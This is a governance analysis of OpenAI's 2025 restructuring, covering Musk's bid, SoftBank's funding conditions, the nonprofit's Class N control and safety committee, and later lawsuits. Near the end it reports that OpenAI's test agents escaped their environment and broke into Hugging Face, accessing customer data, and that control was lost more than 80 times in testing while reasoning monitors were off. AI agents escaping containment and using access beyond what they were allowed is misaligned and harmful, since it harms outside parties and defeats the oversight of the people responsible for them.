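In February 2025, while the advisers were still working on a valuation, a group of investors led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for all the nonprofit's assets. The group was offering to buy the nonprofit's equity, its claim on future profits and its control of the business, though the press called the offer a bid for OpenAI. Under the December plan, the nonprofit would have given up much the same things for a reported $30 billion.

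An outside offer matters for fair value. A charity's directors don't have to sell to the highest bidder, or sell at all. But if they plan to transfer its rights to one group for $30 billion when another has offered more than three times as much, they need a convincing explanation.

Altman replied "no thank you" on X, as Clark and Metz (2025) reported in *Altman says ‘no thank you’ to reported Musk bid for OpenAI*. Two days later Musk said he would withdraw the offer if OpenAI abandoned the conversion, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Rejects Elon Musk’s $97.4 Billion Bid to Buy the Company*. On 14 February the board unanimously refused the offer. In its letter, quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Formally Rejects Buyout Offer*, the board complained of "numerous conditions" and of new ones that Musk's side had added in a court filing. It concluded that the offer was "not a bid at all" and that even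 in its original form it was not in the best interests of the mission. Taylor called it Musk's "latest attempt to disrupt his competition".

The board had good reasons to doubt that Musk's $97.4 billion bid reflected what the nonprofit's assets were worth. Musk was competing with OpenAI and suing it, so he stood to gain from the disruption even if he bought nothing. He also offered to withdraw the bid if the nonprofit promised to keep the assets, which a buyer who really wanted them would not usually do. And a competitor may pay more to take over a rival than the same rights are worth to anyone else.

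Musk's offer was not absurd, however. It came to about a third of OpenAI's $300 billion valuation the following month, for a package that included control. The nonprofit's final stake of 26% would have been worth $78 billion at that valuation, less than Musk had offered, although by then the nonprofit was keeping the right to appoint directors. Taylor's statement that OpenAI was "not for sale" was also hard to reconcile with a plan under which the nonprofit would exchange control for shares. OpenAI could answer that it was reorganising and not selling to an outsider, but the nonprofit would have lost control in both cases.

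Musk's offer was fairly strong evidence that $30 billion was too little for the nonprofit's rights, though it was weak evidence of what they were worth. The offer may also have helped to keep the nonprofit in control. Three days after the refusal, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering special voting powers for the nonprofit, possibly as a defence against unwelcome bids.

### What SoftBank's money depended on

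Fortune (2025) reported in April that OpenAI had argued it needed to end the nonprofit's control to raise money from investors. SoftBank's contract was the best test of this claim, because SoftBank was by far the largest investor in the round and had put a deadline in writing.

On 31 March 2025, SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI and planned for other investors to provide $10 billion of that, according to its *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025). The first $10 billion was due in April. Another $30 billion would follow in December if OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary had completed "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall" by the end of 2025, or in some circumstances by early 2026. Otherwise the second payment would shrink to $10 billion, so $20 billion, half of the round, depended on the restructuring.

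An economic waterfall is the order in which a company's owners collect its profits. At OpenAI, it consisted of the profit caps and the nonprofit's claim to everything above them. SoftBank's published condition concerned money and did not require the nonprofit to give up control. The full contract might have included such a requirement, but SoftBank's behaviour suggests it did not.

When OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control, Altman told reporters that SoftBank remained committed to the full investment, according to ProMarket (2025). Altman had an interest in saying so, but SoftBank's finance chief, Yoshimitsu Goto, agreed the following week. NBC DFW quoted him as saying that "nothing has really changed" and that this was "something that we expected". SoftBank paid the final $22.5 billion of its investment on 26 December 2025. Other investors wanted to invest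 more than OpenAI had planned to accept, and the round closed at $41 billion, according to SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025).

In February 2026, with the nonprofit's control settled, SoftBank committed another $30 billion to OpenAI. It paid the second $10 billion of that in July, according to SoftBank's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026). SoftBank may have had little choice but to go along the previous May because it was already heavily invested, but that cannot explain the new commitment.

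OpenAI was therefore right that investors wanted the profit caps removed, and they had made tens of billions of dollars conditional on it. The claim that they also needed the charity to give up control turned out to be wrong. Some investors may well have preferred a company that no charity could overrule, but they still paid after the May revision kept the charity in control.

### The states' reviews and the Foundation's accounts

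Delaware and California could have objected to the price as well as to the loss of control. Jennings, whom Moelis & Company advised, must have found the terms acceptable, since she let OpenAI proceed. But the Delaware Department of Justice gave no valuation when it announced the result, and the commitments it listed deal with control, safety and advance notice of changes in governance. The commitment closest to a payment gives the nonprofit access to the PBC's research, intellectual property, AI models and staff. OpenAI says that its board also took independent financial advice and approved the terms unanimously. Neither Moelis's figures on the price nor those of the board's advisers are public.

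The OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, valued its interests in the company at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a tax filing that The New York Times obtained in December 2026. This consisted of $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The rights are presumably the warrant, whose value OpenAI had not disclosed at the time of the restructuring.

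If the equity was still 26% of the company, OpenAI was worth about $540 billion and the nonprofit's package came to about 31% of its value. That is more than the 26% in the headlines but well short of the majority that Mowshowitz thought fair. The equity has probably gained value since. OpenAI's valuation had reached $852 billion by May 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Helps Drive up Profits for Japanese Backer SoftBank*, and 26% of that would be about $220 billion, although new investors' shares will have reduced the Foundation's percentage.

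These holdings made the Foundation the largest charity in the United States by assets, ahead of the Gates Foundation and Harvard, according to the Chinese finance site 金融界 in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构，截至2025年底资产价值约1670亿美元* (2026). In 2025 it gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations. This was about $1 for every $4,000 of its year-end assets, though it had held the new shares for only two months by then.

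Giving has since sped up. Over the eight months before December 2026, the Foundation approved $1 billion in grants and paid out several hundred million dollars. When the restructuring closed, Taylor (2025) announced in *Built to benefit everyone* a $25 billion commitment to health research and to protecting society against AI's risks, but gave no timetable. At the recent pace, the Foundation would need about 17 years to approve that much in grants. Almost all of its wealth is in OpenAI shares, so it will have to sell some of them to meet the commitment unless OpenAI pays large dividends.

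## What control the nonprofit kept, and how it has worked

### What the May revision reversed

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI withdrew the part of the December plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control. It kept the rest, under which the for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation, its owners would hold ordinary stock, and the profit caps would end (OpenAI, 2025).

In a letter to staff, Altman repeated that OpenAI needed far more money, perhaps eventually trillions of dollars. He said the caps on investors' profits had made sense when a single AGI project looked likely to dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". This is a weak argument for removing the caps, because if competition keeps profits down, most investors will never reach them and will lose little if they stay. The lower caps on later investments might have mattered sooner, though.

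The new plan resembled the existing structure only in keeping the nonprofit at the top, though Taylor called it "extremely close" to that structure, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*. Until then, the nonprofit's board had managed the for-profit arm directly. A PBC has its own board, and OpenAI did not say in May what powers the nonprofit would have over that board. The two attorneys general negotiated those powers over the following months.

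### The commission on the charitable arm

In April 2025 OpenAI convened a commission of outsiders to advise on how the nonprofit should spend its money. Its members were the labour organiser Dolores Huerta, Monica Lozano, Jack Oliver, Robert Ross and Daniel Zingale, a former adviser to three California governors. Over three months they consulted more than 500 people and 100 organisations through roundtables, requests for information and sessions run by community groups. They chose to start with communities they already knew, so their evidence came mainly from American civic groups, although the nonprofit is meant to benefit all of humanity.

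The Commission to Advise OpenAI's Nonprofit (2025) recommended that the nonprofit spend money to close economic gaps, beginning with fast emergency grants to community groups. It also wanted the nonprofit to help ordinary people understand AI and influence its design, and to give communities more say over the nonprofit's philanthropy. It suggested a "Philanthropy Corps" of OpenAI researchers and others who would help charities use AI.

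The recommendations were not binding, as Newsday reported, and OpenAI's board thanked the commission without committing to any of them. OpenAI did act on some of the advice. In September 2025 it announced a $50 million "People-First AI Fund" for nonprofits, and by 2026 jobs and local communities were two of the nonprofit's four grant areas. But the nonprofit's $25 billion commitment to health and AI risks matched none of the commission's three main recommendations.

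### Who chooses the PBC's directors

The October 2025 agreements finally defined the nonprofit's control. Delaware's terms largely match those in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

The nonprofit holds special shares called Class N stock. As long as it keeps them, its board alone appoints the PBC's directors, and it can also remove them. These shares are separate from its 26% stake, so its control does not depend on the size of that stake.

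Other shareholders cannot appoint directors, but they have a limited power to remove them. A two-thirds shareholder vote can dismiss a director, according to Not For Private Gain, though the other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If votes are proportional to shares, the nonprofit's 26% means that holders of about 90% of the remaining shares would have to vote for a removal the nonprofit opposed. The nonprofit would then choose the replacement. Investors could still remove a director who put the mission first at their expense, and that threat might make other directors more cautious.

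The PBC also needs the nonprofit's written approval to:

- change its mission or its governance guidelines
- sell the company or material assets
- issue more Class N stock
- create other shares that vote on directors, with an exception for some ordinary stock
- change its rules in ways that particularly harm the holder of the Class N stock.

The list does not include prices, product launches or lobbying. The nonprofit's board can also end the whole arrangement by giving up the Class N stock, but its directors would have to justify that as serving the mission.

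The nonprofit must give California's attorney general 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the PBC, weaker Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The agreement does not let the attorney general veto these changes, but the notice period allows time to hire experts at the nonprofit's expense and go to court. Members of the nonprofit's board must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior PBC staff must be available every quarter. The PBC must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.

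### The special rule for safety

On most questions, the PBC's directors have the same balancing duty as under the December plan. But on safety and security questions, the PBC's certificate of incorporation forbids them to consider shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest" besides the mission.

The nonprofit enforces this rule through its board's Safety and Security Committee. The committee can require the PBC to reduce a risk, and can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a PBC director, but he can attend all PBC board meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.

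| Question of control | 2019 structure | December plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who directs the business? | The nonprofit's board | The PBC's board | The PBC's board |
| Who chooses the PBC's directors? | No PBC existed | Not stated; by default, shareholders | The nonprofit |
| What comes first? | The mission | Nothing; directors balance interests | The mission on safety and security; elsewhere directors balance interests |
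| Can the nonprofit halt a release? | Yes | No | Yes, through its committee |
| Does the nonprofit govern AGI? | Yes | Not mentioned | Only through its other powers |

### How a risky release could get through

Suppose again that a new model is ready to sell and the safety staff want six more months of tests. Someone first has to tell the committee how serious the disagreement is. Kolter sees the same information as the PBC's board, but if managers settle the matter among themselves, neither he nor the board may ever hear of it.

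The directors must then agree that the question concerns safety and security. OpenAI has not published a definition or the September 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's powers. A model that could help someone build a weapon surely counts, but one that makes lonely users dependent on it might not. In that case, the directors could weigh the harm against lost revenue.

Next, the committee has to vote on the delay. OpenAI had named four members by the time of the restructuring, according to LAist's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*. Every nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. If the membership stayed the same, three of the four committee members were also directors of the company that would lose money from the delay. When they vote, they must ignore that loss. They also do this work part-time, and most of what they know about a model comes from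 the company that built it.

If the PBC released the model against the committee's orders, the nonprofit could dismiss the PBC's directors. But by late 2026, nine of the nonprofit's eleven board members were also directors of the PBC. The attorneys general could sue, but the 21-day notice does not apply to model releases, so they might learn of the dispute only at a quarterly meeting or from the news.

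### Substantial improvement or illusion

Not For Private Gain called the result a "substantial improvement" on the December plan, mainly because of the mission-only rule and the power to halt releases. It still described the restructuring as contrary to OpenAI's mission, and it called for the mission to come first in other areas too, such as lobbying. It also pointed out that if the shared directors are loyal mainly to the PBC, the nonprofit's power to appoint them mostly protects those directors from large investors such as Microsoft.

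The consumer group Public Citizen considered the nonprofit's control illusory. Members of EyesOnOpenAI, the California coalition that had petitioned Bonta, made a similar criticism. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told LAist that the shared boards created "a bazillion conflicts of interest". The coalition's preferred model was Blue Cross of California, a former nonprofit that gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations after moving assets into a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s. An independent foundation would have solved the problem of shared directors, but unless it also received the Class N stock, it would have had no say over how OpenAI tests and releases its models.

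The attorneys general answered that they had made safety a binding priority and would enforce it. Bonta promised to keep "a close eye" on OpenAI, and Jennings said her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". Delaware Department of Justice officials also pointed to the requirement for a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board. The states required directors who serve on both boards to take annual training in their separate duties. The PBC's own chief compliance officer gives this training with outside lawyers.

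A court could enforce the nonprofit's powers, so "illusory" is too strong a word for them. But using them depends on directors being willing to act against a company they also help run, and the agreements did little to make that more likely.

### What the committee has done

The best evidence of how the committee has worked is Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial in May 2026, which Not For Private Gain quotes. He said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that the committee's requests for more information had delayed other releases. He reported no pushback. Kolter was testifying in a case against OpenAI and had reason to present the committee as effective, but he was under oath and gave a specific number. His testimony counts against the view that the committee is a rubber stamp. It does not show how the committee would fare in a serious conflict,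 because he did not say which models it had delayed or for how long, and OpenAI's managers may not have minded waiting.

The committee also seems to have little staff support. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit employed anyone to oversee the PBC, although it had hired people to make grants. At the same trial, Taylor called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and described the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". This is an odd description from the chair of both boards, because the nonprofit's committee can overrule the PBC on safety.

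The nonprofit could change this fairly easily. The California agreement requires the PBC to give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and if the two disagree, the nonprofit's board decides. Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with this term. But if the nonprofit never asked for staff, then the nonprofit is at fault and the PBC has not broken the agreement.

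### The board and the share sale

The nonprofit had until late October 2026 to find a second director who would not sit on the PBC's board. In July it added two directors, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY, but they also joined the PBC's board. Both run companies that are OpenAI customers. On 9 September the nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to its board alone.

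The critics' *OpenAI Report Card*, which marked the agreement's first anniversary, judged that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". It dismissed Christiano's appointment as last-minute and possibly a publicity move after the Hugging Face break-in. But OpenAI met the deadline about seven weeks early, and Christiano's expertise suits the nonprofit's main remaining job. The complaint about numbers is stronger, since two directors out of eleven cannot outvote the rest. The report card also pointed to a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, personally held equity.

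EyesOnOpenAI had already asked Bonta in May to reconsider the agreement because of evidence from the Musk trial. The coalition wanted an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets and a new review of whether the board was independent, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). It cited text messages between Altman and Microsoft executives that it said raised the question of whether Microsoft had hand-picked the board.

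In July the coalition turned to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of stock markets, because OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026), Bracy and Orson Aguilar warned investors that the nonprofit could sell its entire 26% stake and still control the board through its Class N stock. They urged the SEC to pause the listing or attach conditions until OpenAI fully disclosed such risks.

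Their reading of the Class N terms is correct, and investors should know about them. But the separation mostly helps the nonprofit's mission. The nonprofit can sell shares to pay for grants without losing its right to appoint directors, and with fewer shares it would gain less from a rushed release. However, it would also lose votes it could use to protect a director. If it sold all its shares, other shareholders could remove a director with two-thirds of their votes instead of about nine-tenths.

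### The Hugging Face break-in

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face found that they had accessed five customer datasets.

OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. Not For Private Gain recounts that on 27 June OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed the tests three days later. Its monitors for checking models' written reasoning were not running on the tests.

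The committee's best-known power, which is over releases, did not apply because the harm happened during testing. The committee also oversees model development, so it could have asked about the tests, but it is not publicly known whether anyone told it about the earlier escapes. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee the company's investigation of the break-in.

Not For Private Gain argued that the incident cast doubt on whether the PBC was following the mission-only rule. A violation would be hard to prove, because the rule limits what directors may consider, and staff made the known decisions in June and July. If the directors never heard about the tests, they could hardly have put profit ahead of safety when deciding on them, though their ignorance would be a failure of oversight.

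### The states respond

California was investigating OpenAI before the break-in became public, as Bonta's office had confirmed in reply to a records request from EyesOnOpenAI. In September 2026 it opened an investigation into the break-in itself and served a subpoena on 30 September, according to *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball). Delaware followed with its own investigative subpoena, according to *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026). It is unclear whether Delaware is relying on the 2025 terms.

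On 16 November California Attorney General Bonta sued both the nonprofit and the PBC. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards while assuring the public that it had them. OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta wants court-ordered changes, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant.

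OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the state was singling out one company for a problem every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the break-in.

Bonta brought the case under California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, not for breach of the 2025 agreement. He may have preferred these laws because they apply to any business and because unfair-competition law sets penalties, which the agreement does not. To enforce the agreement's mission-only rule, he would also have to prove what directors had considered in private. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and evidence that its directors had made that choice would also support a later claim under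 the mission-only rule.

The lawsuit also suggests that the agreement has not kept the state well informed. OpenAI had promised regular meetings and timely information about its operations, but Bonta complains that even his subpoenas produced little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages.
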